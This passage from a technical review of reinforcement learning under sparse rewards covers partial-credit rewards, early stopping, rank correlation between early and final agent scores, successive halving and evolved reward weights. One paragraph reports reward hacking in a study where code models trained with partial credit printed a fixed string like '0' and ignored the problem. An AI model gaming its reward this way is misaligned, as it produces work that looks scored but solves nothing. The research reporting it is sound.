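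Partial credit made a much larger difference for a model that never succeeded at the start. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a version of Qwen3-4B on puzzles based on the game Manufactoria, in a programming language they had made up. On the main group of puzzles, the untrained model solved none within 128 attempts each. They tried three kinds of reward:

| Reward | Early result | Final result |
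|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | No progress | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Rises for about 100 steps, then levels off | Under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Share of tests passed, then pass or fail | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps after the switch | Nearly 100% of puzzles solved |

Stopping runs with a success rate below 1% would have stopped the eventual winner. Counting successes over many steps might have prevented this. Each step included 48 × 16 = 768 attempts, so a model with a success rate of 0.1% would produce about 77 successes in 100 steps, while a model with a rate below 0.01% would produce fewer than 8.

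An early rise in the share of tests passed did not guarantee later success either. On a harder group of puzzles, the share rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Li and colleagues also switched rewards after 256 of their 768 steps and got almost the same result as with pass-or-fail reward throughout (40.6% in one attempt and 57.8% within 16). Their models could already solve many of the problems, which may be why the warm-up made little difference.

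*Agnostics* (2025) gives a clear example of a model collecting partial credit instead of solving problems. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in Lua, a less common language. In two runs, they gave a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but produced a wrong answer. During training, reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from correct programs, and the models often wrote programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". A model that always does this averages a reward of 0.2, the same as one that solves a fifth of the problems and crashes on the rest.

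On held-out problems from the same source as the training data, the two partial-credit runs solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for the main pass-or-fail model. On a separate benchmark, the partial-credit runs scored 18.6% and 20.2%, and the main model scored 23.0%. This gap is less convincing because two repeats of the pass-or-fail training with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%.

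Partial credit can also improve the final result if researchers correct for easy tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of tests that the model usually passed and of tests with many others of similar difficulty, and combined the result with a reward for passing everything. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve problems in up to four rounds and measured its success on problems from the Codeforces competition site:

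| Reward | Codeforces problems solved |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, standard GRPO | 31.6% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.4% |
| Reweighted tests alone | 37.6% |
| Reweighted tests plus final outcome | 40.4% |

Partial credit from the reweighted tests accounts for about 5.8 points of the new method's 8.8-point gain over standard GRPO, since the method scored 34.7% without it. The method also scales advantages differently and favours solutions that need fewer rounds. The test weights depend on how often the current model passes each test, so a fair comparison of two models would need to use the same fixed weights for both.

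### Predicting from the first steps whether a group will be useful

When attempts take many steps, it may be possible to recognise a useless group of attempts before they finish. Zhai and Wang (2026) tested this in *Selective Rollout* using ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, made eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, with up to 30 steps per attempt. All eight attempts failed in 25 groups and succeeded in 14, and the other 61 groups were mixed.

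They reasoned that attempts that begin the same way will probably end the same way. For each pair of attempts, they measured the edit distance between the opening sequences of actions, which is the number of actions that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. They divided this by the length of the longer sequence and averaged over all pairs. A result of 0 means all eight attempts began identically.

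Spearman's correlation between this distance and the final variance of the group's rewards was 0.25 at step 5, 0.37 at step 10 and 0.42 at step 15. At step 15, a randomly chosen mixed group had a larger distance than a randomly chosen uniform one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. At step 10, this rate ranged across task types from 48% to 100%, and the two types at 100% had only one or two uniform groups each.

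Zhai and Wang's rule stops a group if its distance is below 0.12 at step 10. It would have stopped 21 of the 100 groups, and 17 of those 21 were uniform (10 all-fail and 7 all-success). It missed 15 of the 25 all-fail groups because the attempts in those groups failed in different ways.

In all four false positives, the model searched the drawers in the same order in every attempt. The model then found the object in some attempts but not in others, so the rewards differed even though the first ten actions matched. Comparing actions alone can't predict this difference in rewards.

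Zhai and Wang chose the threshold on these same groups, so its accuracy there may be overstated. When they ran the 100 tasks again, however, the rule stopped 20 groups, 19 of them correctly. In full training runs with four seeds, it reduced the running time by 10.7%. The final success rate on unseen tasks was 44.0% with the rule and 41.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

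The distance predicts whether a group will be useful for training, not which of two agents is better. A low value can mean that an agent reliably succeeds or is stuck in a loop. Stopping groups early can also distort a comparison, since most successes in ALFWorld come between steps 15 and 25. If researchers counted the stopped groups as failures, the 7 all-success groups alone would lower the measured success rate by 7 percentage points. Agents should therefore complete every attempt during evaluation, even if they train with early stopping.

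### Measuring progress without training on it

Researchers can log a more informative score while the model trains on the pass-or-fail reward. One option is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Li and colleagues give the standard estimate for a problem on which c of n attempts succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one success in 16 attempts, pass@8 is 0.5, because half of the possible sets of eight include the success.

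Pass@k shows how widely a model's successes are spread across problems. Suppose one model succeeds 1% of the time on every problem, and another always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 1%, but pass@64 is about 47% for the first model and 1% for the second. The first model also has more to learn from, since only its groups of attempts at a problem can contain both successes and failures.

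With groups of eight, the share of problems on which every attempt fails is 1 minus the average pass@8, so researchers can calculate it from the training logs. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between this all-fail share and relative performance across checkpoints (saved versions of a model). A strong correlation is unsurprising because both measures depend on how often the model succeeds. Neither pass@k nor the all-fail share can distinguish between models that have never succeeded, such as Sun and colleagues' untrained model.

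The probability that a model assigns to a known correct answer does not have this limitation. It is the product of the answer's token probabilities, though researchers usually add up their logarithms instead. If a solution has 200 tokens and their typical probability rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the log-probability rises from −21.1 to −10.3. The model would still write that exact solution only about once in 28,000 attempts, so a count of successes would probably not show the change.

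Li and colleagues used this measure to study 392 tasks on which every attempt in the group had failed at least one test. A single update based on the share of tests passed hardly changed the log-probability of a correct solution. Adding another correct solution to the group increased it noticeably more. The measure can therefore detect whether an update moves a model towards one known answer.

The probability a model gives to a known correct solution is less reliable for ranking different models. It may fall even as a model's success rate improves, because the model has learned a different algorithm or coding style. Using several correct solutions in different styles would reduce this error. Comparing models with different tokenizers requires total log-probabilities, not per-token averages. If a model reasons before it answers, measuring the answer's probability straight after the question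 also leaves out the reasoning, where most of the improvement may happen.

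## Testing whether the early ranking predicts the final one

Any of these signals will put a set of agents in order early in training, but the order may not last. Researchers can measure how well it lasts on runs that have already finished:

1. Collect finished runs on similar tasks, with saved copies of each agent from several points in training.
2. Score the copies with one frozen signal at several early points, such as 5%, 10% and 25% of training.
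3. Evaluate the final agents by the task metric.
4. For each early point, compare the early order with the final order.

The early copies have to match what the researcher will compare later. Many training programs lower the learning rate (the size of each update) to zero over the planned length of the run. An agent 1 million steps into an 8-million-step run has therefore been trained differently from one whose whole run lasted 1 million steps. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that for this reason each training length may need its own run, although they took snapshots of longer runs to save money.

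### Spearman's correlation and regret at k

Two measures of agreement come from offline reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from recorded data without acting in the environment. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies per task with different settings. They estimated each policy's value from the recorded data alone, then ran the policy in the environment for 100 episodes to measure its actual value. Comparing agents by early scores poses the same problem, because a score that is easy to obtain has to give the same ranking as one that is harder to obtain.

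Spearman's correlation compares the whole order. If agent i has early rank aᵢ and final rank bᵢ, and ā and b̄ are the average ranks, then

ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

When no agents tie, this equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. This is the shortcut used above for the MineRL teams.

Regret at k measures what the researcher loses by keeping only the k agents with the highest early scores:

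regret@k = (best final result of all agents) − (best final result among those k)

Here are six invented agents, with a progress score from early in training and a final success rate:

| Agent | Early score | Early rank | Final success | Final rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 1 | 70% | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0.55 | 2 | 74% | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.51 | 3 | 90% | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0.40 | 4 | 41% | 4 | 0 |
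| E | 0.22 | 5 | 12% | 5 | 0 |
| F | 0.10 | 6 | 3% | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210 ≈ 0.77. A random ranking of the six agents would agree with the final ranking at least this well about 5% of the time.

Keeping only agent A gives a regret of 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points. Keeping A and B gives 16, and keeping A, B and C gives 0. Picking one agent at random gives an average regret of 42. The early score is therefore good enough to discard half of these agents but not to identify the best one.

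The two measures can give very different results. A score that ranked C first and the other five agents in reverse order would have a regret@1 of zero but a correlation of −0.14. Regret is more useful for picking the best agent, and correlation for learning which design choices help.

Sparse rewards produce many ties, and the shortcut formula is wrong when there are ties. Suppose the early score is the success rate, and only A has succeeded. A gets rank 1, and the other five share the average of ranks 2 to 6, which is 4. The shortcut gives a correlation of 0.37, but the full formula gives 0.13. If all six agents score zero, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Regret can still be calculated if the researcher breaks ties at random and averages over the possible choices.

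### Making the test fair

The researcher has to score all agents with the same signal, weights, scaling constants and evaluation episodes, and fix these before looking at the final results. Someone who tries ten sets of milestone weights at four early points in training, then reports the combination with the highest correlation, will overstate how well the signal predicts the final ranking. It is safer to choose the weights and the early point on some tasks and report the agreement between early and final rankings on others.

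Several of these fresh tasks are better than one. *ARLBench* (2024), a benchmark for tuning reinforcement learning algorithms, compared how settings ranked on a few environments with how they ranked on a larger set, at different points in training. Results differed more between environments than between training budgets, so extra checkpoints from one environment are a poor substitute for more environments.

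The final ranking contains errors too. With 100 evaluation episodes each, agents A and B (70% and 74%) would be ranked in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. The metric can also be faulty. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to a benchmark on which language-model agents fix software bugs. The correlation between the old and new rankings of 30 agents was 0.79, so an early score that perfectly predicted the old ranking would have differed noticeably from the new one.

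Running several seeds per agent reduces the noise and makes it possible to estimate an interval for the correlation between the early and final rankings. A bootstrap draws seeds with replacement for every agent, recalculates both rankings and their correlation, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting correlations. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of resampling to find which settings could plausibly be the best at each training budget, and found a range of candidates instead of a single best one.

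Whether the early and final scores should come from the same seeds depends on the purpose. A researcher deciding which runs to continue should compare early and final scores from the same runs, because a lucky start may last to the end of training. A researcher choosing an algorithm to retrain from scratch should take the early scores from one set of seeds and the final scores from another. Otherwise, luck shared by both sets of scores will make the early ranking look more predictive than it is.

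Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, did this kind of validation on a score that is available before reinforcement learning starts. They trained image-processing networks in various ways on recorded Atari play, then tested how well a simple classifier could use each network's output to tell whether a frame came with a reward. One such test took 10 minutes. They compared the resulting ranking with the results of full reinforcement learning on nine games. When they shuffled the ranks 50,000 times, less than 0.1% of the shuffles agreed as closely with the full results. The networks all came from one family of methods, so the result may not extend to a very different design.

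### How well rankings have lasted in practice

Direct measurements of rank agreement in reinforcement learning are scarce. The most detailed recent ones are in Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), *Beyond Success Rates*. They trained four offline algorithms to reach goals in four simulated environments, two with an ant-like robot in a maze and two with a robot arm. For each combination they tried 64 settings with five seeds each, divided training into four phases, and ranked the settings by success rate at the end of each phase. These are the average agreements between one phase and the next:

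| Environment | Spearman's correlation | Top 7 settings still in the top 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium ant maze | 0.57 | about 2.7 |
| Large ant maze | 0.50 | about 1.0 |
| Moving a cube | 0.59 | about 2.0 |
| Scene with several objects | 0.52 | about 2.1 |

The last column is approximate because it is converted from a published overlap measure. A random reshuffle would keep an average of about 0.8 settings in the top seven. In the large maze, the early ranking kept no more than that, although its overall correlation with the final ranking was clearly positive. It could separate good settings from bad ones in general but could not identify the best few.

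The training procedure makes these numbers hard to apply to ordinary runs. After each phase, Töpperwien and colleagues restarted all 64 settings from the same saved agent, so a setting lost any lead it had built up. In an ordinary run the lead carries over, so the agreement could well be higher. But the researchers compared only neighbouring phases, and agreement tends to weaken over longer gaps.

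In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, *Towards Automated Deep Learning* (2018) found high correlations between networks' performance at neighbouring training times but none between 400 seconds and three hours. Most of the networks compared were good, which makes any correlation smaller. Correlations also shrink after a first round of elimination, when only similar agents are left.

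*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) instead measured regret for language models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Regret at a checkpoint was how far the setting with the highest score at that point ended up from the best setting. It was often low or zero well before the end of training. But it did not fall steadily, and the best checkpoint for choosing a setting differed between model sizes, so a stopping point that worked for a small model could fail for a larger one.

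Some researchers use a small model as the early test of a large one. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on school mathematics, using five settings for each. The two rankings of the settings had a correlation of 0.90, which with five items means that a single pair of neighbours swapped places. Random rankings would agree at least this closely about 4% of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but limited. They also found that high learning rates sometimes suited the small model but harmed the large one.

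### Learning curves that cross

An early ranking fails when the agent that learns faster at first ends up worse. This happened with the distance-rewarded arms in Vasan and colleagues' comparison, and it is also common in language model training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that small batches of problems gave better results early on, but larger batches overtook them. Limiting the model to 14,000 tokens per answer also led to faster progress at first than allowing 32,000, but a lower final score.

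They describe each run by a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

Here C is the computation used so far, R₀ the starting success rate, A the success rate the run approaches, C_mid the computation at which it has made half its total gain, and B the steepness. Suppose two runs start at zero with B = 1. Run X has A = 0.5 and C_mid = 1,000 hours, and run Y has A = 0.6 and C_mid = 2,000 hours. After 1,000 hours, X leads by 0.25 to 0.20. Both reach 0.40 after 4,000 hours, and after 16,000 hours Y leads by 0.53 to 0.47.

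Fitting the curve can reveal the crossing before it happens. In their main tests, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 8,000 hours of processor time and correctly predicted the next 8,000. They measured the success rate every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. A varied by about 0.02 across three repeats of the same run, so smaller differences in A between two methods mean little.

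This saves at most half of the computation, and it works only if the curve has started to rise. Khatri and colleagues left out the first 1,500 hours or so because including them made the fits unstable. If the success rate is still zero, almost any values of A and C_mid fit the data equally well.

Curves can even cross twice. Zheng and colleagues trained small and large networks on Craftax, a game in which players explore, fight and descend through a series of levels. The large network was ahead at 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and ahead again at 10¹⁵. They conjecture that agents first learn to fight enemies, which brings reward quickly, and then learn to enter the dungeon, which brings more reward and makes fighting on the first level unnecessary. On this account, an agent switching from one skill to the other does not need a bigger network, so the small one has the advantage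 because it trains on more gameplay for the same computation. The agents' recorded achievements fit this explanation.

A progress score that counted defeated enemies would fall during this switch, even as the agents improved. Logging each milestone separately would show why.

### A new kind of agent

Agreement between the early and final rankings of past agents is evidence that the rankings will agree for similar agents, but it can transfer badly to different ones, as Aphale and Liu (2026) show in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They tested whether choosing the starting point with the highest success rate, as people often do, leads to the best final model. They trained each of two language models to imitate worked solutions to programming problems for different lengths of time, then trained the resulting models with GRPO on a pass-or-fail reward.

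For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the model with the highest initial success rate performed worst during reinforcement learning. Longer imitation raised the initial success rate from 15.1% to 18.7%, but the best pass@10 during reinforcement learning (the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds) fell from 80.6% to 48.1%. Choosing by initial success rate therefore had a regret@1 of 32.5 points. Across all 15 runs, the correlation between initial success rate and best pass@10 was −0.75.

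For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the ranking by pass@10 was the same before and after reinforcement learning. However, only four starting points went through the full procedure, so the rankings would match by chance 1 time in 24, and the final scores were within about 4 points of each other. For Qwen, the same comparison using the averages gives a correlation of −0.70.

Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to variety in the models' answers. Long imitation made the Qwen model produce nearly the same answer every time, so all eight attempts in a group often failed, leaving GRPO no signal to learn from. The DeepSeek model avoided this because it succeeded on 35% to 41% of attempts. A researcher who had validated the initial success rate on DeepSeek alone would have wrongly trusted it on Qwen. The reversal was already visible 50 steps into the 400 steps of reinforcement learning, so a score taken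 then would have revealed the problem.

A score that agreed with final results in the past can also stop agreeing when an agent learns to raise it. Two of the three algorithms that Paine and colleagues tested keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The third, D4PG, searches freely for actions with high estimated values, so it tends to find actions whose values are overestimated. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, the estimates ranked D4PG's policies highest when they were actually the worst. Re-estimating the values with a separately trained network reduced the error but did not remove it.

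Before relying on an old validation for a new algorithm, a researcher should train at least a few agents of the new kind to the end. A mix of high and low early scorers is a better test of whether the ranking holds than the top scorers alone.

### Stopping runs by successive halving

Once a signal has passed these tests, researchers can use it to save computation. *Successive halving* starts many runs, stops the worse half after a short time, gives the others more training, and repeats this until one is left. With eight agents and a full run of 8 million steps:

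| Train up to | Agents | Extra steps per agent | Steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 | 1 million | 8 million |
| 2 million | 4 | 1 million | 4 million |
| 4 million | 2 | 2 million | 4 million |
| 8 million | 1 | 4 million | 4 million |

The total is 20 million steps if the surviving runs continue from where they stopped, compared with 64 million for training all eight to the end. If each round starts from scratch instead, the four rounds take 8 million steps each, or 32 million in total.

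The early cuts are useful only if the early scores help predict the final ranking. Suppose every agent scores zero until after the second cut. Both cuts are then random, so the best agent survives them with probability 4/8 × 2/4 = 1/4. The researcher would have the same chance of success after drawing two agents at random at the beginning, training both to 4 million steps and continuing the better one. This would take 12 million steps in total, saving the 8 million that the first two rounds waste.

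Errors accumulate over successive cuts even when the scores carry some information. If the best agent survives each of three cuts with probability 0.8, it survives all three with probability 0.51. To estimate these survival probabilities, a researcher can count how often the eventual winner was in the top half at each planned cut in the old runs.

One remedy is to wait longer before dropping any agents. Training all eight agents to 4 million steps and then continuing only the best one takes 36 million steps in total, 44% fewer than fully training all eight. Another is to drop agents based on a progress score that has already begun to separate them.

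*Hyperband* (2016) runs several versions of successive halving because the right time to cut candidates is uncertain. Some versions start with many candidates and cut early, while others start with few and train them for longer. In an example in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), the most aggressive version starts with 81 candidates and keeps a third at each cut. The cautious versions use extra compute, but they limit the harm if early scores are misleading.

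*Hyperband* found that its most aggressive early stopping would have been enough on most of its benchmarks, and it describes early stopping as generally safe for neural networks. That advice does not carry over easily to reinforcement learning. *Bayesian Optimization Over Iterative Learners with Structured Responses* (2022) reports that Hyperband and its variant BOHB did much worse on reinforcement learning tasks, most likely because a learning curve there can be flat for a while before rising again. Researchers still use Hyperband on such tasks. *Quantity vs. Quality* (2020), for example, applied a version of it to deep reinforcement learning, with the number of training steps as the budget.

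Stopping rules based on zero reward need particular care. Chen and colleagues stop a trial if its training reward stays at zero for five steps in a row. This suited their tasks because the models already had some success on them. With 48 hours of computation, their method reached 88.2% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 86.4% without early stopping.

On a harder task, the same rule could easily have stopped a run that went on to succeed. Sun and colleagues' successful run on the Manufactoria puzzles spent about 450 steps below 1% success. If the true success rate during those steps was 0.1%, then with 768 attempts per step, 46% of the steps would have contained no success, and the probability of at least one streak of five empty steps would have been about 99%.

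A few of the runs that successive halving rejects, chosen at random, are worth finishing, because this may be the only way to notice that the early ranking no longer predicts the final one. In the example, finishing one agent that was cut at 1 million steps takes another 7 million, which is a lot compared with 20 million. The same approach can also divide training time among surrogate rewards instead of agents, as ORSO does.

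### Counting hits before training

A simpler test, which needs no early ranking, is whether the untrained policy reaches the goal at least 10 times in 20,000 steps. This threshold, from Vasan and colleagues, is based on how their algorithm learns. The algorithm stores the last 100,000 steps and draws 256 of them at random for each update. At 10 hits per 20,000 steps, the full store contains about 50 steps that reach the goal, and about one update in eight includes at least one of them.

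They tried the threshold on four real robots that had to find a target using a camera:

| Robot | Time limit per attempt | Hits in 20,000 steps (five-run average) |
|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | 3 s | 12.6 |
| Franka arm | 6 s | 13.0 |
| Franka arm | 30 s | 7.8 |
| UR5 arm | 6 s | 14.4 |
| Create mobile robot | 15 s | 18.8 |
| Vector mobile robot | 30 s | 11.0 |

Counting took 13 to 33 minutes per robot. All four robots then learned their tasks, with five training runs each. This suggests that 10 hits are enough, but it doesn't show that fewer would have failed, because every robot had at least one time limit that passed. The evidence that more hits lead to better learning comes from simulation, where Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents for each of several time limits. The threshold would probably change for an algorithm that stores or samples its experience differently.

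The count can also show whether a planned cut comes too early. Suppose the untrained policy reaches the goal once per million steps on average. An agent that has not yet improved then has a 37% chance of having no success in its first 1 million steps. About three of the eight agents in the halving example would still have no successes, and luck would largely determine which three.

### Rescaling the return

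Even nonzero returns can rise unevenly with skill. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. According to Hilton and colleagues, it takes some skill at aiming and dodging to reach an average of 5 or 10 points, but not much more to get from there to 15 or 20.

They correct for this with *intrinsic performance*. The researcher trains a family of networks of different sizes in the same way and records the least computation any of them needs to reach each return. An agent's intrinsic performance is the amount recorded for its return. Suppose the family needs 1 unit of computation to reach 5 points, 4 units to reach 10 and 5 units to reach 15. Three agents with those returns then have intrinsic performances of 1, 4 and 5. Their returns are equally spaced, but the second agent's intrinsic performance is much closer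 to the third's than to the first's.

On this scale, learning curves followed a simple formula in several games after an initial period:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^α + (E_c/E)^α′

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the network size, E is the number of environment steps, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. This makes it easier to predict how a larger network or a longer run would do.

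Converting returns to intrinsic performance does not help rank agents early in a sparse-reward task, because intrinsic performance depends only on the return. A higher return never gives a lower value, so the order of the agents and Spearman's correlation stay the same. Agents with equal returns get equal values, so eight agents that all have a return of zero are still tied after the conversion.

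Zheng and colleagues use a different scale, based on the Elo ratings of chess players. They run every agent on the same 1,024 versions of a game and treat each version as a match, won by the agent with the higher return. Equal returns count as half a win for each agent. A standard statistical model then turns the win rates into ratings.

These ratings were much easier to extrapolate than average returns. A line fitted to runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations predicted the best rating at 10¹⁸ to within about 45 points in both games, while the same kind of line for average returns predicted very poorly in Craftax. At 10¹⁹ operations, the predicted ratings were about 80 points too high.

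Elo ratings have the same weakness as intrinsic performance when successes are rare. Suppose one agent succeeds on 3 of the 1,024 versions and another succeeds only on a different one. The first wins 3 matches, loses 1 and draws 1,020, which puts it less than 1 Elo point ahead. Deciding the matches by a progress score would break most of the draws, but the ratings would then measure progress and need the same validation as any other progress score.

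### Tasks with a known best policy

In most environments nobody knows how good an agent really is while its reward is zero. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, built artificial tasks in which this is known exactly. A fixed network generates the best action for every state before training starts. At each step the environment compares the agent's action with the best one and calculates

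r̂ = max(0, 4 × (0.25 − average error))

where the average error is the mean distance between the two actions, each of whose components lies between 0 and 1. A perfect action scores 1, and an action with an average error of 0.25 or more scores 0.

An action with an average error of 0.1 therefore scores 0.6, and one with an error of 0.2 scores 0.2. The designer can make the reward sparse in two ways without changing the rest of the task. The first way is to replace every score at or below a chosen minimum with zero. With a minimum of 0.7, both actions score zero, although the one with an error of 0.1 is much closer to the best action. The second way is to add up the scores and give the agent the total only every k steps.

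Because the true error is available at every step, a researcher can train the same agents with frequent and with rare rewards, rank them early by a candidate signal, and compare that ranking with their true errors at the same step. An early ranking can fail because the signal misranks the agents at that step or because their true order changes later. This comparison separates the two causes, whereas the final results of ordinary runs show only their combined effect.

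These tasks have no doors, keys or dead ends, and an agent does well by choosing an action close to the best one at every step. A signal that works on them could still fail in a maze, where an agent may have to move away from the goal before reaching it.

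## Training on the surrogate while selecting on the task metric

Researchers can train agents on different surrogate rewards and still compare them fairly, as long as they judge every agent by the task metric. This arrangement has two levels. In the *inner loop*, each agent trains on its own surrogate. In the *outer loop*, the researcher or a search program measures the task metric, keeps the better agents and drops or changes the rest. If A(w) is the policy that results from training on surrogate w, and F is the task metric, the outer loop looks for

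w* = the surrogate w with the highest F(A(w))

The agents do not have to learn from F, so it can be as sparse as one win or loss per game.

### Why surrogate returns cannot rank the agents

Returns under different surrogates are in different units, and rescaling them does not help much, because different surrogates reward different things.

Scoring every agent with one shared surrogate puts them all in the same units, but the order can still be wrong. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, give an example from Wipe, a task in which a simulated robot arm cleans dirt off a table. They tuned the reward weights, the learning settings (such as the learning rate) or both, then scored the resulting policies in two ways:

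| What they tuned | Task metric (dirt wiped) | Return under the default surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 101 | 108 |
| Reward weights | 108 | 77 |
| Learning settings | 132 | 134 |
| Both | 136 | 127 |

Tuning only the reward weights improved the task metric slightly but cut the default return by more than a quarter. The default surrogate rewards the arm for touching the table, so a policy that leaves some dirt and keeps wiping until time runs out can get a higher return than one that finishes quickly.

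The mismatch can appear in one version of a task and not in another. In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) trained agents for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, using four methods of choosing reward weights. In one kitchen, the method with the highest shaped reward (146.1) had the lowest sparse reward (47.1, against 59.3 for the best). Spearman's correlation between the methods' shaped and sparse rewards was −0.2 in that kitchen, but 0.8 and 1 in the other two.

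### Evolving rewards for Capture the Flag

The best-known use of the two levels is in DeepMind's *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map, and the team that captures more flags wins. Each agent takes 4,500 actions per game, so the final result gives very little information about any one action.

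The agents trained on 13 game events, such as picking up the opponents' flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that player back to base. Each agent had its own weight for every event. The weights started at random sizes between 0.1 and 10, positive for helpful events and negative for harmful ones. The outer loop then changed them by *population based training*:

1. Train 30 agents in games against one another, each on its own weighted events, and favour matches between agents of similar skill.
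2. Estimate each agent's Elo rating from the results.
3. Periodically compare an agent with another one chosen at random, using the ratings to estimate how often a team of one would beat a team of the other.
4. If the estimate crosses a threshold, set at 70%, replace the losing agent with a copy of the better one, including its policy, reward weights and learning settings.
5. Change the copied weights and settings by 20% up or down, each with a probability of 5%.
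6. Let the new agent play 1,000 games before changing it again.

Training lasted about 450,000 games per agent, which leaves room for at most about 450 rounds of changes.

A baseline agent that trained only on wins and losses learned nothing. Another that trained on Quake's standard points improved but levelled off below strong human players. The agents with evolved rewards clearly beat those players. Two professional games testers practised against a pair of these agents for twelve hours and won only 25% of games on random maps.

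The wins-only agent played against copies of itself, without a population, so the reward was not the only difference. Two other versions allow a better comparison of rewards because both used a population and differed only in their rewards. On a variant of the game without opponents, the version with Quake's fixed points scored 14 flags per match, and the version with evolved weights scored 23. Adding a memory that worked at two speeds raised the score to 37.

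The evolved reward weights changed during training. Agents at first received a large reward for picking up the flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for losing a flag doubled. An agent could therefore receive different returns for the same game at different times, so even a single agent's surrogate return was not a reliable learning curve.

The method is less useful for finding a surrogate to reuse elsewhere. A copied agent keeps everything it learned under earlier weights, so its rating doesn't show whether its current weights would train a new agent well. Jaderberg and colleagues also describe the outer loop as greedy. If new weights need more than 1,000 games to improve an agent's play, a rival may replace the agent first.

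### Tuning reward weights and learning settings together

Dierkes and colleagues avoid the problem of inherited skill by training a separate policy for every combination of reward weights and learning settings. Their search program, DEHB, combines an evolutionary search with Hyperband's successive halving. It trains many combinations for a ninth of the normal length, more promising ones for a third, and the best for the full length. With PPO on LunarLander, in which a probe must land as quickly as possible, these lengths are about 111,000, 333,000 and 1 million steps.

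The program scores each combination by the task metric, averaged over three seeds. A whole search takes as much training as 133 full runs with PPO, or 80 with SAC, another standard algorithm. The researchers ran every search five times and retrained the best combination from each with ten new seeds.

One experiment on LunarLander tested whether reward weights and learning settings depend on each other. It varied one reward weight and one learning setting at a time over a grid of 100 × 100 values, with ten seeds at every point. The best weight for distance to the landing platform changed a great deal with the learning settings. The best weight for speed depended on them less, and the best weight for tilting hardly at all. Some reward weights failed with every value of the learning setting. A researcher who fixes the learning settings before comparing surrogates may therefore learn only which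 surrogate suits those settings.

These are the median results when the search looked only at average task performance:

| Task and algorithm | Default values | Reward weights tuned | Learning settings tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, PPO (landing time, lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Ant, PPO (distance walked) | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO (distance walked) | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
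| Humanoid, SAC (distance walked) | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |

Tuning both the reward weights and the learning settings helped most on Humanoid, the hardest of these tasks, and gave no advantage on Ant. Much of the benefit may come simply from trying different reward weights. When the program chose the weights at random and evolved only the learning settings, the Humanoid results were still 5,112 with PPO and 5,913 with SAC.

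The task metric can also account for reliability. In another set of searches, Dierkes and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of the task score from its average. On Humanoid with PPO, this reduced the variation between episodes from 7% to 1% of the average, and the distance stayed about the same.

The short runs were useful because distance walked and dirt wiped can differ between policies long before any of them performs well. If the task metric were a success rate that was still zero for every policy after a ninth of training, the first cut would be random.

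### ORSO: dividing training time among surrogates

*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong et al., 2024) treats the choice of surrogate as a *bandit problem*, like that of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate surrogate is one machine, or arm, and pulling it means training that candidate's policy a little further. Unlike a slot machine's payout, the policy's score changes as it learns.

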